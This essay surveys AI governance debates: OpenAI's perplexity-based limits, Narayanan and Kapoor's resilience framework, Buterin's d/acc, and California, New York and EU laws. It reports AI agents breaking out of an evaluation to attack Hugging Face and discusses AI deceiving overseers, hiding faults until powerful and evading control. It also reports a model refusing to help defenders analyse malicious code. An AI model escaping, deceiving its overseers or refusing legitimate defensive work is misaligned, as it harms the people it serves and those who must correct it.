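How a change comes about therefore matters as well as where it leads. When people change their values because they have heard new arguments or lived in new conditions, and can still change them back, their grandparents' dislike of the result is weak evidence of a catastrophe. There is more reason to call a change a catastrophe if a small group or an AI imposes it, or if it removes people's ability to reverse it. Gradual disempowerment could remove that ability even if people accepted every step. A permanent attempt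 to prevent all further change would also remove it.

### OpenAI's proposed limits relative to people

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by its head Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. They want AI developers to agree on limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would apply even to perfectly aligned AI, because people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. Developers could relax the limits as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, they would have to show they had sufficient safeguards.

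Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, although never building it could mean permanent stagnation in Bostrom's sense. They want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind, and say that OpenAI's pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

The measure they favour, alongside other tests, is perplexity. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities p₁, p₂, … up to pₙ, then

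log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 would have a log-perplexity of 1.04 and a perplexity of 2.8, which is about as uncertain as a choice between three equally likely tokens. Lower scores mean better predictions.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure eight days earlier. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain scores until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he also writes that AI could help produce major advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that these might come faster than advances in monitoring.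 The table adds a score that Microsoft published for its own model and converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model or event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.82 | 44% | Microsoft's MAI-2 Base |
| 0.76 | 47% | OpenAI's models begin producing groundbreaking mathematics |
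| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

The scores come from predicting text in OpenAI's internal codebase, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), so they don't directly measure intelligence relative to people. Even fairly weak language models predict the next token better than humans do, so a human score on the same test would not show where to set a limit.

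Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki himself on several weaknesses of the metric. Reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable but doesn't lower its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger jumps in ability. Developers also use different data.

Models also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/4. One treats the word as a single token, so its uncertainty is 1.39 per token. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, so its uncertainty is 0.69 per token, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026) warns in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied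 that adjusting for it is easy. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests measuring uncertainty per byte of text instead, which would correct for the different tokens but not for the different data.

A harder problem is that perplexity reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress in between came from later training and from reasoning. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of that progress. Mowshowitz still finds the measure useful and wants other companies to publish their scores. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI models, also calls perplexity a natural number to track.

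Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, adds that developers could deliberately worsen a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities they care about. He would limit AI research itself, because better methods keep accumulating even when nobody trains a model past the limit. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to cheat than most alternatives, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

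Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Their proposed first test would require developers to show that people can still monitor what the models do, which has become harder as models have improved. The test would help against an AI that hides its plans, but it would do little against gradual disempowerment, because an AI that is no more intelligent than people and completely open to inspection could still replace them if it were cheaper.

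In a post quoted by NDTV Profit (2026), Altman says society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. He recognises the need for consent more clearly than Sutton does, but doesn't explain how anyone would obtain it. A vote in one country would exclude most of the people affected, and an agreement between AI companies nearly all of them.

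## The case for resilience over prevention

The limits OpenAI proposes make sense if AI could soon become too capable for people to control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this is unlikely, and that drastic attempts to prevent it would probably make the world less safe. They call AI normal because they expect it to spread over decades and remain a tool that people control. A normal technology can still matter as much as electricity or the internet. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, society's ability to limit the harm AI does and recover from it.

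### Why the effects may be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a method from the later stages that bring it into use, which can be slow even when invention is rapid. Invention produces new capabilities, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often after firms, habits and laws have changed. In a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates invention with large language models, innovation with an AI code editor, and early adoption with people making simple apps with AI.

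Electric power did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Productivity rose once owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. AI use also looked limited in August 2024, when 40 percent of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

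Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so the tool had partly learned to predict what doctors already knew.

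In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of this, and finds AI's economic effects so far consistent with its being a normal technology. But he thinks its dangers are abnormal, because new abilities emerge that even its developers didn't expect. Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption is no reason to expect cyberattacks to grow gradually, even though it is a reason to expect gradual job losses. Their case on attacks depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

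### Why people might stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor consider "superintelligence" a confused idea. They argue that people became powerful by using tools and that AI is another tool, so the right comparison is between an AI and people using AI. They expect AI to far outperform such people only in a few tasks, such as chess, where speed of calculation is decisive. They predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI became vastly more persuasive than people, controlling it would be much harder.

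Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing. They want to stop capable systems from acquiring enough power to cause a catastrophe, using methods that engineers already know. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. A circuit breaker stops it when some measure passes a safe threshold. Designers can also make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would either start approving everything automatically or lose business to a less careful competitor. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it.

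They think companies will mostly want this control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Where the harm falls on other people, they want regulation to fill the gap, as it did after deadly steamboat and mining accidents. This argument is persuasive for unreliable AI, but less so for the gradual loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which doesn't depend on AI making mistakes.

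Narayanan and Kapoor call deception by AI "a mere engineering problem", although an important one. They expect AI to help detect it, and they point out that developers can inspect a system's internals. The attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 makes the problem look harder than it did in 2025. In *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, Sabin (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. The attack also came from an internal test, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to arise mainly after deployment.

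### Why they distrust extinction probabilities

Shulman and Thornley base their safety budget on Toby Ord's estimates of catastrophic risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the published estimates of extinction risk from AI too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Nobody has comparable records or rules for AI extinction. The effects of a policy are also uncertain, including whether it would raise or lower the risk.

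Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They think it resembles the danger from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. An estimate that nuclear war has a 10 percent chance of breaking out within a decade is different, because there is no existing answer for more observation to reveal.

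But a speculative risk can be large. If astronomers couldn't measure an asteroid again until it was too late to deflect it, governments would have to act on the 2 percent estimate. Waiting for better evidence about AI is reasonable only if the evidence will come before the catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor also have to judge likelihoods themselves. They describe slow change as the median outcome they expect, and they recommend some policies that would be dangerous if that expectation is wrong.

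Their argument about liberty doesn't depend on the numbers. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. Governments should therefore prefer measures that people with very different values can accept, and that will help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are false. People who fear AI can reply, much as Haggstrom does, that nobody asked them either, and that AI companies rely on beliefs about safety which they reasonably reject.

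### The case against restricting access

Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Governments can control chip exports, require licences to build or distribute models, or ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most such measures for three main reasons.

Restricting access concentrates power in the few companies that still have it and the officials who supervise them. It also leaves fewer outside researchers able to study the most advanced systems. If most products rely on the same few models, a flaw in one model affects every product built on it, much as worms in the 2000s spread through Windows computers that shared the same flaws. A society that relies on keeping a model secret is badly prepared if someone steals it.

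The third reason is that prevention is hard to enforce. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make, yet preventing their spread has still taken decades of inspections and sometimes military confrontation. The methods for building AI are widely known, and training costs keep falling. Governments can partly make up for this by controlling advanced chips, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard US export controls on chips as a modest measure. But they think open models follow the most advanced ones within months, so a government trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to control open models too, then ordinary online access, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They ask supporters of restriction to say where the controls would stop.

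They don't oppose every restriction. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. As a warning, they cite the US government's past restrictions on exporting encryption software and its criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later governments reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

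They also doubt that developers can make a model refuse all harmful requests. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for an advertising campaign or a fraud, but email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message. Models can also refuse legitimate requests. Express Computer's *When the sandbox breaks* reports that when Hugging Face asked a leading US model to help analyse the attack on the company, the model refused to process the malicious code because it couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, instead. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that frustration over this led Nvidia to start an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools.

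The example is good evidence that defenders need capable AI, but weaker evidence that everyone does. AI companies could verify defenders and give them special access. That would be fast for a large software company but slow for a small hospital that nobody has checked.

### What they would do instead

Narayanan and Kapoor divide their preferred measures into four groups. They think the first three will help whatever AI turns out to be.

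| Aim | Examples | If AI could become superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger society | Protect the free press and fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Capacity to understand and respond | Fund research on risks, require transparency, hire technical experts in government | Still helps |
| Direct defences | Early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, AI tools for defenders | Still helps |
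| Openness and competition | Release open models, spread regulation among several bodies | May make AI harder to control |

In their 2026 reply to Thompson, they apply the third group to particular dangers. Security experts could use AI to test schools, hospitals and power grids, and earn rewards for reporting flaws. To guard against biological weapons, governments could require synthetic DNA companies to screen orders, and could track access to dangerous materials. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz listed a national policy for nucleic acid screening among the week's news in *AI #196*.

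These measures burden AI companies less than restrictions do, but they require far more people to act. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work, since it has to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies. Restricting a few companies is easier. By their own account, new technology spreads slowly, so hospitals and schools may be slow to adopt defences too. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz describes an October 2026 leak that exposed a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, a day before a fix was available. He expects many small websites never to recover. AI may have had nothing to do with the flaw, but AI that finds such flaws quickly would make slow repairs more harmful.

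### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, made a related proposal, which he calls d/acc, in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralised and differential. He argues that people should deliberately speed up technologies that make it easier to protect oneself than to attack others, and prefer those that don't put a central authority in charge. Buterin is more concerned with which technologies people should build than Narayanan and Kapoor, who mostly discuss policy.

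Cleaner indoor air is one of his examples from biosecurity. Filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or disable airborne germs without anyone identifying them first. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Halving transmission would lower that number to 1.5, and the disease would still spread, but a 70 percent cut would lower it to 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink. Cleaner air works the same way against a natural virus and one designed with AI, although it does nothing against a disease that spreads through water.

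Formal verification is an example of the same approach in computer security. Programmers prove mathematically that software meets a written specification, so an attacker can't find a flaw of the kind the proof excludes, however good the attacker's AI is. The attacker can still exploit something the specification left out, or trick a person into handing over a password.

As well as defence, Buterin has considered a pause that would give the world time to build resilience. In a follow-up published in January 2025, he discussed creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment, if weaker measures such as legal liability weren't enough.

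### A harm with no recovery

The case for resilience is weakest when a single failure would be fatal. Suppose society faces 100 dangerous incidents and its defences have a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If each failure is something like a large power cut, society suffers one on average and can learn from it, but a 1 percent failure rate is far too high if any failure would kill everyone.

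Narayanan and Kapoor reply that resilience, as they define it, includes making harm less likely when a shock occurs as well as recovering afterwards. They add that the same defences protect against human attackers and misaligned AI, because both would have to get through the same hospital networks or buy the same biological materials. They also doubt that the first failure would be fatal. A robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run something important.

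Adding layers of defence helps. If an attack must pass three independent layers that each stop 90 percent of attacks, only one in 1,000 succeeds, and the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds falls to about 10 percent. But a very capable AI might get through all three layers by the same method, for example by deceiving the people who run them, and the extra layers would add little.

The paperclip example also works less well for an AI that can hide its faults, because an AI that behaved well until it had enough power would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that developers can look inside a system and use other AI to catch it, and that no system should have so much power anyway. They may be right, but they concede that some harms have to be prevented. The remaining dispute is whether good engineering and limited permissions are enough, or whether governments also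 have to restrict which systems anyone may build.

One stolen model may also be enough to defeat restrictions on access. This is a reason to want resilience even when the restrictions are strict, but it doesn't show that resilience can replace them.

### What they concede and what they maintain

In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the spread of AI won't be smooth by default. They think AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, as the early internet did when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also agree that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. Testing before release, for example, could give defenders time to fix the flaws a new model can find. But they maintain that such delays last only months, and that a society that relied on them would suffer more when one breakthrough made powerful models cheap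 to train.

Narayanan took much the same position in July, shortly before the Hugging Face attack became public. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defends the framework "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he calls existential threats a valid worry but expects AI's large effects to take decades.

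Narayanan and Kapoor's main later evidence concerns whether AI can take over AI research. Their *At a glance* lists an August essay titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. In the study of the same name by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and they provide little evidence about next year's models. As of early September, the list of the pair's most important essays included none specifically about the attack.

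### Where the two sides agree

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. Both sides agree that alignment is unsolved and that nobody should rely on it as the last line of defence. They would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and keep today's systems from controlling nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that a rapid, secret improvement in AI's abilities would be dangerous.

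Some of the predictions they shared are already in doubt, including that AI in early 2029 would be unable to discover new science independently. Less than a year after they wrote this, OpenAI claimed that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Mowshowitz reports that Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, have since proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a computer can check a mathematical proof without an experiment, whereas a new drug still needs trials. That fits their theory, but AI research can also be done largely on computers, and *AI 2027* expects the acceleration to start there.

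The two sides disagree about strong AGI, their term for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. At the time, the three *AI 2027* authors' median dates for it ranged from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need long experience in the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They grant that their framework would have failed if strong AGI arrived within a decade, and that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement succeeds.

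Not everyone who rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's framework wants tighter restrictions. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that slow initial effects don't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. But it says their policies may be right for the opposite reason: AI is abnormally powerful, so it is more dangerous to slow down defenders while adversaries advance.

The practical disagreement is mostly over the fourth group of measures. *AI 2027* predicts that other methods of control will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, and so treats solving alignment as essential. If that is right, open release would put systems that nobody can control into many more hands. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing openness cautiously while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But open release would be harder to reverse than a government's decision about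 how many regulators to have, because nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it.

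## Laws written against catastrophic AI harm

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to require transparency and protect whistleblowers, but they oppose most limits on who may build powerful AI. American laws against catastrophic AI harm are mostly consistent with that position. Companies must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but officials can rarely keep a model off the market. California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53.

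### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm". According to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), this included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that a model helped someone make or use. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and acts by a poorly supervised model that would be crimes if a person committed them, provided they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Other harms of similar gravity also counted.

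Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a detailed safety protocol and be able to shut down every copy under its control. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent this. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release or use the model. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model had to identify their customers and be able to cut off their access.

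If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a training run that used $1 billion of compute, those limits are $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a violation. The judge would have had to decide whether the risk of something that has never happened was unreasonable, which is hard, but someone outside the company could have blocked a dangerous release before anyone was hurt.

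### Why the governor vetoed it

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which would give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions.

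The first objection is partly right, because a small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements. But before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, and not what the model will be able to do. This makes a compute threshold a crude but workable way to decide who has to run tests. The second objection applies better to ordinary harms, such as a hospital relying on a bad diagnosis, than to catastrophic ones. A model that can help design a weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a writing assistant.

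Newsom seems to have become less worried about the threshold. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which also applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The law requires both the harm and the conduct, although a summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the number of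 victims and the kinds of conduct as alternatives.

This definition leaves out two of the outcomes that people fear most. One is gradual disempowerment, which isn't a single incident. The other is tyranny by a federal government that first makes its actions legal, because the statute excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what they do if it is, how they protect models from theft and how they manage the risks of using them internally. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three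 months. All developers of covered models must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may not punish employees who work on these risks for warning the authorities.

The legislature dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its rules for companies that rent out computing power, its annual audits and, most importantly, its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. SB 53 as passed requires no audits, though an earlier draft would have required them from 2030. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, the delay was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

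A company that breaks SB 53 can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for the fine. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to it. If a life is worth $10 million, the figure Jones uses, 50 deaths are a loss of $500 million, or 500 times that maximum. Families could still sue for damages under other laws, which may deter a company more. But no fine or lawsuit can deter extinction very well, because nobody would be alive to enforce the law or sue.

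Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework, so promises that used to be voluntary are now binding. But the developer still writes those promises, and it may weaken them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### How the two texts apply to the Hugging Face attack

Under SB 53, a company could plausibly conclude that it did not have to report an attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Theft of a model or loss of control over it is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If an attack hurt nobody and did less damage than that, the company would have to report it only if the agents had deceived the company itself to get around its controls, outside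 a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

SB 1047 had a much lower threshold for what counted as an incident. A model only had to act on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, and the attack appears to clearly qualify. But even SB 1047 might not have prevented it, because the ban on using dangerous models exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and the agents were in an evaluation when they broke out. OpenAI would have had to rely on the security measures that the bill required before training.

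Disclosure can still prevent some harm indirectly. A company may fix a weakness because it would be embarrassed to publish it, an outside researcher may notice a missing test, and an employee with legal protection may speak up in time. These effects are hard to measure, and they depend on somebody acting on the information. California's emergency services office doesn't have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027.

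### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, began as a rather different bill but ended up close to SB 53. The EU AI Act covers many uses of AI, but the table includes only its duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm named | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage | As in SB 53 | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, basic rights or society |
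| Main companies covered | Developers using over 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million | As in SB 53 | Developers using over 10^25 operations, and others the European Commission names |
| Main duties | Publish safety plans and risk summaries, report incidents in 15 days | Publish safety plans, report incidents in 72 hours | Test models, reduce the risks, secure the models, report serious incidents |
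| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The EU's duties are the strictest of the three. A developer has to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them, and a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined $1.5 billion. The European Commission can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing. This lets the Commission intervene before a catastrophe, but only in the European market. The Commission could not stop an American company from training a model in the United States or using it internally there.

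Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in 2026, which requires annual audits, a requirement California had dropped. An audit can reveal that a company isn't following its safety plan, but it can't make a weak plan adequate. Annual audits are also infrequent for companies that release several models a year.

### What compliance costs

Claims about the cost of these laws come mostly from people with a stake in them. Fortune (2024) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, called it a "light-touch bill" that would not impede innovation in any way. The companies opposing it said it might, but neither claim includes a cost estimate. SB 53 requires a study of what a public computing cluster would cost California, but it does not require one of what compliance costs developers.

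By a rough estimate, disclosure is cheap for the largest companies. If a developer needs 20 extra staff at $500,000 a year each, it would spend $10 million a year. That is 2 percent of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, but 0.02 percent for one with $50 billion. At five times that cost, disclosure would still be trivial for the larger company but painful for the smaller one. Under laws that can delay or block a model, a few lost months could cost far more than compliance staff.

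Complying with different rules in several states also costs more than complying with one set. Chilson (2026), in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, warns that differing state laws could make it impossible for any company to build products that comply with all of them. He heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute and supports the White House's plan to override such laws. His warning seems exaggerated for catastrophic risk, where New York has largely followed California, but it may be fair for the many state laws on other uses of AI.

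### Whether Congress will override the states

In 2025 the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI rules. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress, in a four-page framework, to override many of them. Under the framework, states would keep their general laws, including ordinary liability for harm. Congress had not passed such an override by early December 2026. If it does, SB 53 will by its own terms not apply where the federal law preempts it.

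The Fox News opinion article *AI raises the stakes for national security* (2026) argues for a single federal standard on the grounds that states acting alone can often only hold companies liable after the harm. SB 1047 is a counterexample, since its main duties applied before release. But the article has a point about expertise, because only the federal government can test a model against classified knowledge of weapons.

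In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects Democratic control of both houses of Congress, which begins in January 2027, to revive AI legislation that has largely stalled. Senator Maria Cantwell published an outline in October that calls for federal standards. The outline doesn't address the patchwork of state laws, an omission that the Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* criticizes. Any bill would have to survive a veto by a president who wants light regulation.

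### Amodei's proposals for federal law

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supported SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, but in June 2026 he wrote that such laws were no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for the government to treat advanced models like aircraft, which must pass safety tests before carrying passengers.

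Under the June proposal, every model above a compute threshold would be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could run the tests or license private organisations to do so. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release.

Amodei's proposal of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), goes further and sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and the government could block either step as well as release. The Hugging Face attack, which came from a system inside the company, shows why controls before release matter. Independent evaluators would also work inside each company with the same access as employees. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause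 and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei gives the example of banking supervision, in which a regulator's representatives work alongside the bank's own staff.

The fourth principle would limit how fast AI can improve itself. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones. A regulator could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. Suppose each generation of AI takes six months to build the next. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to nine months. If automation cut the six months to one, the same wait would lengthen the cycle from one month to four. The rule would therefore slow progress most when AI is advancing fastest, and a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year. Companies could keep working with older models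 during the wait, so the real slowdown would be smaller. The rule also wouldn't limit how much each generation improves on the last.

The fifth principle is meant to deal with large jumps in capability. The law could cap the compute that companies use to make models more capable, or forbid them to train or use models beyond certain levels of ability until their safeguards had improved enough. Amodei prefers the second option and would leave the hardest decision, where to set the levels, to a regulator that may not exist yet.

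The head of Anthropic wants federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, says companies would also remain liable for harm even if they had followed every rule. A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October. UA.News says one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state law.

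Some critics think this is far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts the plan's underlying assumption that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptably small.

Others fear the power to block a model. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already proposed that the Energy Department examine advanced models before release. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that their bill would let the department nationalise the technology if it thought a disaster likely enough. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that a president could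 shut down models because he dislikes what they write. It calls for a hearing before a judge and a clear numerical threshold, such as the 50 casualties or $1 billion that Anthropic's draft borrows from SB 53. The hearing is a good safeguard, but the threshold is less helpful than it looks, because officials deciding whether to block a model would have to predict casualties rather than count them.

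### Whether the rules protect the leading companies

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules of their industry to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, makes a similar charge in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He says that leading companies can afford many lawyers, and that rules aimed at these companies let them write the law and shut out everyone else. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) also want Congress to protect start-ups from large incumbents. They too have an interest in the rules, because they work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups.

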